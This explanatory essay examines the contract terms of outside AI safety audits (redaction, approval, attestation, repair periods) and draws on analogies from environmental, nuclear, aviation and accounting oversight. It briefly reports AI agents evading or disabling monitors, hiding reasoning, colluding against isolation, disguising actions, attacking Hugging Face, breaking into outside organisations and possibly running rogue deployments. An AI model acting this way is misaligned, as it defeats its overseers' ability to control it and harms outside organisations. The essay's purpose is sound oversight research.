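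METR made concessions in return. Any company could leave without public notice at any point before it approved the release of its information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company started and then withdrew. Companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. At the top of the report, METR states that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to those conclusions.

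Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk, from October 2025, handled redactions more openly. Sabotage here means a model acting on its own, against its developer's wishes, in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic wrote the report itself and gave METR both the full text and the version it planned to publish. It asked METR to comment publicly on four points:

- what kind of material Anthropic had cut, and how much;
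- whether Anthropic's published reasons for the cuts were good ones;
- whether the cuts struck a reasonable balance between Anthropic's interests and the public's;
- whether any cut mattered to METR's disagreements with the report.

Anthropic marked each redaction where it occurred. The redactions were fairly small and concerned how Anthropic filters its training data and trains its models, how the models differ between generations, and the status of internal research. Anthropic said it made them to prevent misuse and protect commercially sensitive information, and METR agreed that all the redacted material fell under those two reasons.

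METR did recommend one improvement, which was for Anthropic to summarise the redacted passages explaining why it had ruled out dramatic differences in capability between certain models. METR had relied on this explanation in its own assessment. The final report describes what Anthropic shared with METR, including an estimate of how much more effective computing power went into training Claude Opus 4, but omits the figure. METR told readers that no other redactions were material to its assessment. Readers can't check the figure, but they know what it measures and which conclusion depends on it.

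METR's review also had to go through Anthropic's publication review under a mutual NDA. Anthropic changed nothing and agreed to link to the review as written. METR again had only an informal understanding that Anthropic would check for leaks rather than judge the conclusions, so Anthropic's review may have differed from OpenAI's approval right more in practice than in legal power. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) released *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* together with METR's review and an internal one. Anthropic has continued to show METR the material it cuts from its public reports. METR (2026) received the unredacted text of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which concerns Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, drew on five passages that the public can't see.

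Auditors of OpenAI's models have also been able to describe redactions. In an online comment, METR's Lucas Sato listed what was left out of the public version of METR's 2025 report on GPT-5: details of a checklist that OpenAI had answered, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. He said none of this affected METR's conclusions.

METR and Redwood had less freedom in their pilot at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. They agreed to publish only a broad summary and gave OpenAI the right to redact sensitive information from it. CNA reports that, unlike in some earlier evaluations, they could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, though they expected more transparency in future. A developer might want this rule because the position of a redaction can hint at where a weakness is, but a sentence such as "OpenAI removed two passages about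 faults it has not yet repaired" would give an attacker very little help. The rule could also harm the developer, because if OpenAI had cut nothing, the evaluators might have been unable to say so.

Apollo won back the right to discuss redactions in its November agreement with OpenAI. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo will publish one report on training incentives and another on evaluations, internal use and whether OpenAI could detect subversion. Each will cover methods, conclusions and limitations, including questions Apollo couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but may not request redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them. Apollo calls its rights to describe the conditions of its work "meta-transparency"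 and considers them an essential part of the pilot.

These terms are a clear improvement, but OpenAI can still limit the evidence that supports the conclusions Apollo publishes, as UA.News notes. Apollo could therefore publish a serious accusation with almost nothing to back it up. It is also unclear what happens if Apollo thinks a requested redaction is unjustified. Apollo writes that OpenAI may "request" redactions, which might suggest that Apollo can refuse, but EconoTimes reports that OpenAI may remove confidential information from the final report.

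### Attestation

Apollo also agreed not to publish information based on discussions with OpenAI employees unless it establishes the finding independently or OpenAI provides a formal attestation (a statement confirming the fact). If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

Suppose an engineer tells an auditor that a cluster ran without monitoring for six weeks. The auditor first looks for proof in the logs. If it finds none, it asks the developer to attest that the cluster was unmonitored between two dates. The developer can confirm this, correct it or refuse. This procedure protects the developer against rumours and misunderstandings. A signed statement is also better evidence than an anonymous remark because the company would have trouble denying it later, though a cautious lawyer may advise against signing for the same reason.

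The rule also makes OpenAI's list of approved interviewees riskier for staff, because the company can tell from the request what one of them has said. An auditor can reduce this danger by asking the developer to attest to a long list of statements before any interviews. In its review of Anthropic's sabotage report, METR similarly sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, then asked to interview employees who hadn't seen the answers. METR published the questions but couldn't publish the answers. By the time of publication, it had interviewed only one employee and noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

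The checklist also shows that a company can honestly confirm something that turns out to be doubtful. Anthropic first answered that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because it can teach a model to hide what it is thinking. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. An attestation should therefore explain how the company checked the fact. A company that had never looked for an unmonitored cluster could truthfully say "we know of no unmonitored cluster", so it is better to have it state "we compared our billing records with our monitoring logs and found no unmonitored cluster".

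### Choosing the terms

An approval right and a redaction right can protect a developer's secrets equally well, as long as somebody at the company reads the draft. But if the developer does nothing, the report is published under a redaction right and stays unpublished under an approval right. A redaction right is clearly better for the public, and the developer mainly gives up the power to suppress the whole report.

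However, an unlimited right to redact can come close to a right to approve the report, because nearly everything in an audit of internal use is non-public. Anthropic's cuts to METR's October 2026 assessment show how much a developer can remove even when the auditor is free to state its conclusions.

The contract should list the permitted grounds for redaction. Reasonable ones include trade secrets, details that would help someone attack the company or misuse its models, and personal information about employees or customers. "Commercially sensitive" is too broad, because it could cover any finding that would bring bad publicity. A narrower version would cover only information that a competitor could use to improve its own products.

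OpenAI also reviews publications for factual accuracy. This is reasonable because auditors make mistakes, and a false accusation could do a lot of damage. But if a report can't appear until the developer agrees that it is accurate, the developer can block it by disputing any fact. The auditor could instead promise to consider every correction and print the developer's reply where the two still disagree.

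A developer's right to review a draft also needs a deadline. METR gave companies one week in early 2026, which was enough because the companies had already decided what non-public information METR could use. A first review of a long technical report might reasonably take 15 working days. If the developer hasn't replied by the deadline, the auditor should be free to publish.

Some findings should not be published until the developer has fixed the weakness they describe. A contract could let the developer withhold a passage about an open weakness until it fixes the problem or 90 days have passed, whichever comes first, while the rest of the report appears on time. For comparison, the public summary of OpenAI's summer pilot appeared 72 days after the work ended. Some repairs take longer than 90 days, and in those cases the auditor could report that a weakness exists without explaining how to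 exploit it.

None of the terms described above provide for an independent arbiter to settle disputes over redactions. The parties could choose one before the audit starts, such as a retired judge with a technical adviser. The arbiter would read only the disputed passage, in confidence, and decide within ten working days whether it fell under one of the listed grounds and whether a paraphrase would protect the secret. Developers may dislike showing secrets to another outsider, but they would do so only when the auditor objected to a redaction. Both sides would also have less reason to press weak claims, since the arbiter could reject them.

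The terms also make no exception for imminent danger. An auditor might discover that a copy of a model is running outside the company's control, or that someone is stealing model weights. Under the secrecy clauses OpenAI published, the auditor could warn only OpenAI unless a law required disclosure to others, and often none would.

A contract could require the auditor to alert the chief executive and the board's safety committee within 24 hours of finding an imminent danger. If the company had not contained the danger 48 hours later, the auditor could inform a named government body, such as CAISI in the United States. Developers could reasonably worry about false alarms, especially from an auditor who misreads an internal test in which the company had removed a model's safeguards. This is a good reason to define imminent danger narrowly, so that an ordinary gap in monitoring wouldn't qualify,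 and to send the warning to one agency in confidence instead of to the press.

The parties should also agree on what the auditor may say if the audit ends early. METR offered companies the option to withdraw silently, which may make sense in a pilot with several companies. In an audit of a single developer, that option would let the company cancel as soon as it saw a bad draft, without anyone outside being told. The contract could at least let the auditor publish the dates, the agreed scope and the fact that the developer ended the work.

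### One finding under four contracts

Suppose a developer has promised to monitor all internal use of its models. An auditor draws 400 sessions at random from six months of that use and finds no monitoring record for 12 of them, or 3%. Allowing for chance, the true share is probably between about 2% and 5%. Billing records show that all 12 sessions used an unreleased model on one new cluster. An engineer says in an interview that her manager had known about the problem for six weeks, but the auditor finds no document that confirms this.

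The developer's managers read all of this in the full report, but the contract determines what the public could read. The wording in the table is invented and assumes the developer uses its powers to the full.

| Contract | What the public could read |
|---|---|
| Approval right, as in OpenAI's published clauses | Nothing |
| Developer's own report with marked redactions and an auditor's review, as at Anthropic in 2025 | Developer: "Our monitoring covered [redacted] of internal sessions." Auditor: "We disagree that this amounts to full coverage, and the redacted figure is material to our disagreement." |
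| Broad summary with undisclosed redactions, as in the summer pilot | "We reviewed the monitoring of internal use, found gaps in its coverage and recommended improvements." |
| Protected conclusions, redactable evidence and attestation, as in Apollo's terms | "The developer did not monitor all internal use. It redacted the number of unmonitored sessions, so readers cannot judge the size of the gap. It declined to attest to when managers learned of the problem." |

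Under the first contract, the public could read about all 12 sessions if the developer approved the whole report. If the developer refused, outsiders couldn't tell whether the audit had taken place, because the auditor couldn't disclose the refusal either.

Under the second contract, readers can see where the missing figure belongs. But the developer writes the main report, so it might prefer to correct its claim before anyone outside sees it. An earlier version of METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report listed 17 minor issues and 6 significant ones, and the published version lists 9 and 3, partly because Anthropic had addressed many of METR's points. In the invented case, the developer could change "all internal sessions" to "about 97% of internal sessions" and publish without redactions. Readers would get an accurate figure, but they might not learn that the company had believed something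 else before an auditor checked.

The broad summary is accurate, but readers learn very little from it. "Gaps in its coverage" could describe 12 of 400 sessions or 200 of them, and readers wouldn't know that the evaluators had counted.

Apollo's terms produce the clearest statement that the developer broke its promise. They also let the public know that the auditor asked about the managers, which could cause trouble for the engineer because few other people would have known.

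An added clause in which the developer agrees not to redact figures that compare its conduct with its public promises would fix the main weakness in Apollo's terms. Publishing "12 of 400" reveals no trade secret and doesn't help an attacker once the cluster has a monitor. The developer might even benefit, because readers who see that the number is redacted may well imagine something much worse than 3%.

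## Whether confidentiality and scope limits make developers more willing

Limits on what an auditor may check or publish deprive the public of information. Defenders of these limits say that without them, fewer developers would agree to an audit. METR and Redwood let this possibility influence how they edited their report on the Hugging Face attack.

The defence of these limits works only if they bring in developers who would otherwise refuse, and if the resulting reports are still useful. Suppose three of ten developers would accept an audit with full publication, while five would accept if some of the findings stayed confidential. The softer terms add two developers, but the public learns less about the three that would have accepted anyway. If a full report is worth 1 to the public and a limited report is worth *v*, the softer terms are better only if 5*v* > 3, or *v* > 0.6. If the same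 three developers would accept either way, the softer terms only reduce what the public learns.

Nobody seems to have run a trial to test whether confidentiality and scope limits make AI developers more willing to be audited. The next best evidence comes from the terms developers have accepted so far and from similar bargains in older industries. Many of those bargains offered companies immunity from punishment as well as secrecy, or relied on companies to report their own faults, so their results don't all apply to a confidential outside audit.

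### Which terms AI developers have accepted

Few developers used outside evaluators in 2023 or 2024, although any developer could have asked them to sign a non-disclosure agreement. The option of secrecy was evidently not enough to persuade most developers to use them. The 2024 blog post *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* said that METR had tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 before their release in the first half of 2023, but seemed to have had no special access since. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists nine evaluations between March 2023 and April 2025 and marks seven as partnerships, all with OpenAI or Anthropic. The other two evaluated DeepSeek models without the company's involvement.

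A wider group of companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, took part in METR's first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026. METR's lawyers, Neal & Leroy (2026), describe a negotiated pilot that gave METR technical access to each company's models. The companies controlled their own non-public information and could withdraw silently, but none could veto the public report.

The public still learned a good deal. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR thought the agents could not hide a large one from an active investigation, or keep one running if the company made shutting it down a high priority. It expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

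As part of this work, a METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors its agents. Acting as a misbehaving model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. Monitors that could also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the attempt almost immediately, so METR thinks it would be very hard for current models to evade the monitors this way. METR was able to publish these findings, which are uncomfortable for the companies, despite confidentiality about the underlying evidence.

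Meta's participation is probably the best sign that careful terms can attract a reluctant developer. A few months earlier, the Future of Life Institute's index had found no mention of external testing at Meta. But Meta may have joined because its rivals did, or because it trusted METR. It also gave up the veto over publication that OpenAI reserves in its published clauses. If the terms did persuade Meta, control over its own secrets and the option to withdraw without publicity may have mattered more than control over METR's conclusions.

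The main agreements since 2025 differ in both scope and secrecy.

| Date | Developer and outsider | Scope | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Anthropic and METR | Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk | Anthropic reviewed METR's text; METR could comment on redactions |
| February–March 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, each with METR | Risks from AI agents inside the companies | No veto; each company controlled its own non-public information |
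| June 2026 | OpenAI and METR | GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI had to approve METR's post |
| July–August 2026 | OpenAI, with METR and Redwood | Monitoring of internal agents | Broad summary only; no independent disclosure of redactions |
| October 2026 | Anthropic and METR | Risks, incidents and company practices | No veto; METR can publicly dispute redactions |
| October 2026 | Anthropic and SecureBio | One chapter of a risk report | Anthropic must approve publication |
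| November 2026 | OpenAI and Apollo | Four claims about subversion | OpenAI can redact evidence; Apollo can explain the effect |

Anthropic's two October agreements suggest that a developer's willingness depends partly on how well it knows the auditor. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of evaluators. Those in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, and those in the top tier also get employee-like access. SecureBio is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom afterwards. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) explains that Anthropic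 can't publish everything about its safety work, so it gives outsiders deep access and they share evidence and reasoned conclusions about the risks.

On this model, confidentiality helps secure a first audit, and later audits can be more open. METR's own history with Anthropic fits the model, since METR reviewed several of the company's risk reports before it got employee-like access. If SecureBio is still in the lowest tier after two or three good reviews, the model will be much less convincing.

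Google has tried to protect secrets with technology instead of a contract. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 2026) describes a test in a cryptographically secure environment, meant to keep the test hidden from the developer and the model's weights hidden from the evaluator. This could make developers more willing to be audited, without restricting what an evaluator concludes. However, the pilot's scope was modest. It used Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's lightweight models, according to *Google DeepMind Seals Gemini Test to Protect Benchmarks* (Abdullahi, 2026).

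### Pressure on developers in 2026

In the autumn of 2026, developers accepted more outside scrutiny while giving up some control over what outsiders could publish. Reuters, citing two people familiar with the talks, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control as recently as 5 October. Both companies disputed parts of this account. Ten days later, Anthropic announced that it could not veto METR's findings. This suggests that secrecy was not the main thing that made developers willing, since they would then have become more reluctant as their control weakened.

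A likelier explanation is that developers had more to lose by refusing. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, and Anthropic had disclosed that its own models broke into outside organisations during tests. The White House Accord and news of the FTC's investigation followed in September. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California's governor signed two laws that month, one setting standards for independent verification organisations and the other creating a register of evaluators. He also asked a group of experts whether the state should require developers to embed evaluators. Nearly 30 countries supported a joint statement calling for independent evaluations. ITPro notes that OpenAI then announced its four assessors in the same week that California sued it.

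Too much was happening at once to isolate the effect of the contract terms. The two companies that signed the most agreements also had the most embarrassing incidents to explain. Executives' public support is also a poor guide to their companies' willingness. The evaluators' September open letter, published by AI Evaluator Forum, links to supportive posts by Elon Musk and the heads of Google DeepMind and Microsoft, but none of their companies had announced an embedded evaluator by early December.

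### Environmental audits in the United States

American environmental law provides better evidence because the rules differed between states. Oregon passed the first environmental audit privilege law in 1993, and roughly half the states eventually adopted a privilege, immunity from some penalties, or both. A privilege keeps audit documents out of court, so a company can use it to keep a violation secret. To get immunity, a company usually has to report the violation to the regulator and correct it.

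The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) offered leniency, but not secrecy, to companies that reported their own violations. Under its 1995 audit policy, *Incentives for Self-Policing*, a company that found a violation through systematic checks, reported it promptly and corrected it could avoid the entire part of the fine based on the violation's seriousness. A company that met every condition except the systematic checks could have that part reduced by 75%. The EPA could still recover any money the company had saved by breaking the rules, and companies that caused serious harm did not qualify.

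The EPA opposed audit privileges, partly because it thought companies didn't need them. It cited a 1995 survey by the accounting firm Price Waterhouse. The few companies in the survey that did no environmental audits mostly saw no need for them, and ranked confidentiality among their least important reasons. Companies may not have answered frankly, and most of those surveyed already did audits. But a 1998 study for the National Conference of State Legislatures also found no sign that facilities audited more in states with audit laws. By October 1999, about 670 organisations had used the EPA's policy to report actual or possible violations at more than 2,700 facilities.

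*Coerced Confessions* (Jodi Short and Michael Toffel, 2008) compares facilities that had and hadn't disclosed violations under the policy, looking at their recent dealings with regulators, their legal protection and the pressure from their communities. Facilities were more likely to disclose if regulators had recently taken one of several kinds of enforcement action against them, and if the law gave them immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed. Inspectors don't choose facilities at random, and states with immunity laws differ in other ways, so the comparison can't prove that either factor caused disclosure. Still, it suggests that companies are more likely to report violations when they fear getting caught and expect leniency for reporting first.

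Sarah Stafford reached a compatible result for hazardous waste in *Should You Turn Yourself In?* (2007). Facilities that regulators inspected often were more likely to disclose, and those that disclosed were less likely to be inspected later. She noted that a facility could therefore disclose strategically to keep inspectors away.

The disclosures weren't always very informative. In *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004), Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico compared violations disclosed under the policy with those the EPA found through ordinary enforcement. The typical self-reported violation was relatively minor, and more likely to involve paperwork than emissions. The main reason not to apply these results directly to AI audits is that a company reporting on itself chooses what to look for and report, while an outside auditor may find what the company would have left out.

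The studies support immunity more strongly than secrecy. In AI, the equivalent might be a rule that reduces penalties for faults that a developer discovers through an outside audit, reports to a regulator and repairs. Brundage and colleagues propose a related measure for frontier auditing. They suggest "targeted safe harbors" for good-faith safety research and auditing, available only if the auditor follows established best practice. If immunity also covers private lawsuits, victims may find it harder to get compensation. Limiting it to government penalties would avoid most of that problem.

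### Confidential reviews of nuclear plants

The nuclear industry is a closer comparison because its reviewers come from outside the company under review. American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. About every two years, INPO inspects each plant with a team that includes staff from other utilities. It rates the plant from 1 (the best) to 5 and gives the results to the utility's chief executive, but doesn't publish them. The chief executives also hear one another's ratings at an annual meeting.

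Every company that operates a commercial nuclear plant in the United States belongs to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). This isn't strong evidence that secrecy makes companies willing, because refusing would be very expensive. The industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, requires membership and takes INPO's ratings into account when it sets premiums. The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission also inspects the plants itself and can shut them down.

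INPO's reviews show how confidential findings can still influence a company, since an insurer can charge more and a chief executive can be embarrassed in front of rivals. But secrecy can leave a weak company under too little pressure. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees describes the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, which INPO had criticised privately for years with little result. The NRC ordered the plant to shut down in 1987 after learning that operators were sleeping on duty, and INPO's criticism helped force out the utility's leaders only after the shutdown.

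The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) voluntarily gave safety reports to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) on condition that the agency keep them private, and a campaign group sued to obtain them. In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC could withhold the reports, partly to protect the government's ability to get such information voluntarily. However, the judges were predicting how companies would react, and had no comparison with an industry whose reports were public.

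Criticism from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations finally became effective at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission posed a threat to the operator. AI developers have no equivalent regulator, so a confidential review of a developer would lack such a threat unless insurers, large customers or the board supplied one.

### Protected reports in aviation

Part 193 of the federal aviation regulations, in force since 2001, lets the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) withhold voluntarily provided safety information if it first finds that disclosure would discourage people from providing it and that having it would improve safety. The FAA can still release the information for purposes such as correcting a dangerous condition or supporting a criminal investigation. Requiring these findings for each type of information is better than assuming that everything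 must be secret.

Who receives a report can matter as much as the promise of secrecy. The FAA started a confidential reporting scheme for pilots and others in 1975, but a year later it handed collection of the reports to NASA, which has no power to punish pilots. People who promptly report an unintentional violation generally avoid a penalty. The scheme has received well over a million reports, though nobody can say how many came because of the secrecy and how many because of the leniency.

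The Southwest Airlines case shows how a lenient scheme can go wrong. In March 2007 the airline told the FAA that it had flown 46 aircraft without required inspections for cracks in the fuselage. The FAA accepted the report under its voluntary disclosure programme but failed to check that the violation had stopped. Southwest kept flying the aircraft, which according to the FAA made 1,451 more flights over the next nine days. Two FAA inspectors later took the matter to Congress, and the agency proposed a $10.2 million penalty.

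These schemes mostly collect reports from airlines and their employees, so they are weak evidence of whether a company would let an outsider search its records. They are more relevant to staff interviews, because a developer's engineers, like pilots, have reason to fear losing their jobs for being honest.

### Twelve months to repair

In the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, Congress used confidentiality to encourage audit firms to fix their problems. The Act has the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspect the firms that audit companies listed in the United States. The board publishes the faults it finds in particular audits, without naming the clients. It publishes criticism of a firm's overall quality controls only if the firm fails to address it to the board's satisfaction within 12 months of the report.

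Accounting firms can't refuse these inspections if they want to audit listed companies, so the rule isn't direct evidence of willingness. But it shows how a firm can have a strong reason to fix its faults while they are still secret. Albert Nagy's *PCAOB Quality Control Inspection Reports and Auditor Reputation* (2014) found that firms lost market share after the board published criticism of their quality control. Phillip Lamoreaux's *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016) compared foreign auditors that the board could inspect with others whose governments kept it out. Those open to inspection reported more weaknesses in their clients' controls and more doubts about whether clients would survive. Inspections therefore seem to improve behaviour even though part of each report may never be published.

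The public can wait years for the rest. In October 2011 the board released criticisms of Deloitte's quality controls from a report it had completed in May 2008. If a firm does fix its controls in time, its clients' shareholders may never learn what was wrong.

Developers can keep a flaw secret while they repair it and disclose it later. In 2025, CAISI found two new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. When CAISI combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents, its attack worked about half the time and could have let someone remotely control the computers that the agent was using. OpenAI disclosed this itself that September. An audit contract could require such disclosure, so that the report would eventually include a description of the fault and how long the repair took.

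### Boundaries that companies draw themselves

There is less evidence on whether narrow scopes attract companies. The most familiar example is SOC 2, a type of report that American accountants write on how a company protects its customers' data. The company describes the system the report will cover. The report must cover security, but the company can leave out availability, confidentiality, privacy and the accuracy of processing. It can also choose a Type 1 report, which assesses the design of the controls on a single date, or a Type 2, which also tests whether they worked over a period. Customers usually have to sign an NDA to read the report.

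ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to determine the boundaries of the AI management system it wants certified. A developer could include the team that sells its public products and exclude its research clusters. The certificate should state the scope, but a certification logo on the developer's website usually omits it.

Many technology companies have agreed to SOC 2 audits, and Anthropic announced an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025, well before it accepted embedded evaluators. This fits the view that companies accept audits more readily when they set the scope. But many business customers require a SOC 2 report before they buy, which may explain its popularity better than the flexible scope does. A fair test would compare similar companies whose customers had the same requirements but whose auditors offered different scopes.

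Recent AI agreements are no more conclusive. OpenAI might have refused the broader assessment that METR first proposed, in which case narrowing the scope made possible an audit that wouldn't otherwise have happened, or it might have accepted after another month of negotiation. The fuller assessment that Transluce and OpenAI plan for early 2027 will help show whether narrow first audits lead to broader ones.

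### A developer's decision in numbers

A simple calculation shows how a repair period could change a developer's mind. Suppose a developer thinks an audit has a 30% chance of producing a serious finding. A clean report would be worth 10 to it, a published failure would cost it 30, and the audit itself costs 2. The units don't matter, and refusing is worth 0. If the auditor publishes immediately, the developer can expect

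0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 30 − 2 = −4.

It refuses. Now suppose the contract gives it time to repair a fault before publication, and that it succeeds in 80% of cases. If it does, the public sees the same favourable report as if the auditor had found nothing. Readers know this and trust the report less, so it is worth only 6. The chance of a favourable report is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.94, and the developer can expect

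0.94 × 6 − 0.06 × 30 − 2 ≈ 1.8.

It accepts. The result depends on the invented values, though, and changing just one of them far enough reverses it.

| Assumption | Value in the example | The developer refuses if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Share of failures repaired in time | 80% | Below about 63% |
| Value of a favourable report | 6 | Below about 4 |
| Loss from a published failure | 30 | Above about 61 |
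| Chance of a serious finding | 30% | Above about 56% |
| Cost of each successful repair | 0 | Above about 7.7 |

The assumption about repair costs is the most doubtful, because adding a monitor to one cluster may be cheap while retraining a model could cost more than the audit's whole benefit. A twelve-month repair deadline is also too long for AI, because a developer could replace the faulty model before then and never have to repair it.

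The calculation also assumes that refusing has a payoff of zero for the developer. If lost contracts or trouble with legislators lowered that payoff to −5, the developer would accept immediate publication, which has a payoff of −4. The public would then get prompt reports without any concession. This may be roughly what happened in the autumn of 2026, and it agrees with Short and Toffel's finding that enforcement pressure encourages disclosure.

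With immediate publication, only developers with less than a 20% chance of a serious finding accept an audit. A repair period raises that limit to about 56%, so the audit reaches companies that need it more, though the riskiest still refuse. Developers with less than about a 12% chance would prefer immediate publication because their favourable reports would be worth 10 instead of 6. An auditor could therefore offer both options and state on the report which one the developer chose. Readers might then become more suspicious of developers that chose the repair period, and if the value of a favourable report fell below 4, the developer in the example would refuse again.

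Suppose there are 100 developers like the one in the example, about 30 of which have serious faults. With immediate publication and no penalty for refusing, all 100 refuse and nobody finds the faults. With the repair period, all 100 accept, about 24 repair their faults, and the public reads about the other 6. This makes the public much safer. But if the developers would have accepted immediate publication anyway, the repair period hides 24 failures from the public and lets those faults persist until the deadline approaches.

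The contract could reduce this cost by requiring the final report to mention every serious fault, including repaired ones. Developers would lose some of the benefit of secrecy, although readers would probably think much better of a repaired fault than of an open one. Such a report might be worth more than 6 to the developer, because readers would no longer have to wonder whether a favourable report had left out serious faults.

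### Developers who want only the badge

Some critics would expect generous terms to attract developers that want only the reputation of having been audited. Such a company will look for a narrow scope, an undemanding auditor and a confidential report. If it can find all three, a developer that accepts a thorough audit gains little extra reputation from it.

The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme wasn't an audit, but it offers some evidence that a respectable label can attract companies without making them better. The programme asked member companies to follow a code of environmental practice, but for years it had neither outside verification nor explicit penalties for ignoring the code. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (Andrew King and Michael Lenox, 2000) found that members improved their environmental performance more slowly than non-members.

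Commercial auditors have noticed the danger too. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), an opinion piece about the White House Accord, argues that a credible market would also protect auditors who work properly from being undercut by those who don't. Brundage and colleagues want standardised contract terms to prevent companies from shopping for favourable auditors. An auditor's other business with a developer is also a concern. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Accenture, Anthropic's evaluator, runs a joint business group with Anthropic under a partnership announced in December 2025. In an experiment in Gujarat, auditors understated pollution when factories chose and paid them.

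In the worked example, if a lax auditor accepts every claimed repair without checking, a developer never faces a published failure. Its expected payoff is 6 − 2 = 4 whether its chance of a serious fault is 1% or 100%, so even the worst developer agrees to the audit. Once readers realise this, a favourable report should be worth almost nothing.

Defenders of confidentiality can reply that what a company fixes matters more than its motives, so a developer that joined only to improve its reputation could still end up safer. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that companies that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves later improved their compliance and environmental performance. Whatever its reasons for agreeing to the summer pilot, OpenAI says it has since patched weaknesses that METR and Redwood found.

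This is a good reply if someone other than the developer decides whether the repair worked. METR and Redwood had not verified OpenAI's fixes when they published their summary, so the pilot didn't meet that condition. If a developer had left a cluster unmonitored, the auditor would need to return before the deadline, stage a few incidents there and see whether anyone responded.

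## Judging what an audit report supports

After an audit, a developer may tell the public that independent experts have reviewed its safeguards. This can be true even if the experts saw little and reached few conclusions. Readers can't inspect the company, but they can learn a lot from how the auditor describes its work. It helps to ask these questions in order, because a bad answer to an early one can make the rest unimportant.

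1. What did the developer claim? If no claim could have turned out to be false, the report contains only opinions.
2. What did the audit cover, and who decided? A developer that chose the models, dates or clusters may have left out the faulty ones.
3. What access did the developer refuse? A list of what the auditor received is useful, but a list of what it asked for and didn't get is better.
4. What did the developer redact, and on what ground? A missing figure matters most if a conclusion depends on it.
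5. Who selected and paid the auditor, and does either of them have other business with the other?
6. Has anyone outside the company verified the repairs?
7. When does the conclusion expire? Look for the date of the evidence, which may be months before the date of publication.

### The report on the Hugging Face attack

METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face is a good report to try these questions on because it is open about its limits. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) set out to answer seven agreed questions about what OpenAI's agents did and why. It found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

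OpenAI chose the period the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July 2026, and almost all the transcripts the investigators reviewed came from 7 July or later. The scope excluded earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure, the company's internal inquiry and its planned repairs. The report is therefore not evidence that the attack was isolated, or that OpenAI has dealt with the cause.

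The access was good and improved as the work went on. OpenAI supplied about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning, and enough capacity on its models to analyse them quickly. The extra visits mattered because, until the third one, the investigators had mistaken an agent's name, which appeared often in the agents' writing, for a phase of a project. If they had stopped after the two days first planned, they might have published that mistake.

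A small fraction of the relevant activity was missing from the data. The agents had also disguised some of their actions in roughly 7% of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated, although only on a small scale. Financial auditors sometimes face forged records too, but here the AI systems under investigation had done the disguising, and the investigators relied on other AI systems to read most of the evidence.

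OpenAI could redact any non-public information except a high-level description of the scope and terms. Wijk and colleagues quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning in their private report. OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, citing intellectual property, so they paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases. They state at the top that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else that was important to their conclusions. A reader should probably still trust the report's counts more than its tone, because they changed the draft's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, and had also worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in.

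METR took no payment from OpenAI, but it used roughly $400,000 of free credits to run experiments on OpenAI's models. The credits were hardly a reward, since they went into the investigation. METR's wish to be invited back is probably the more important conflict of interest.

Conclusions about OpenAI's current agents drawn from findings about July 2026 go out of date, because the company keeps changing its models and controls. The findings still stand as a record of what happened that month, unless new evidence corrects them.

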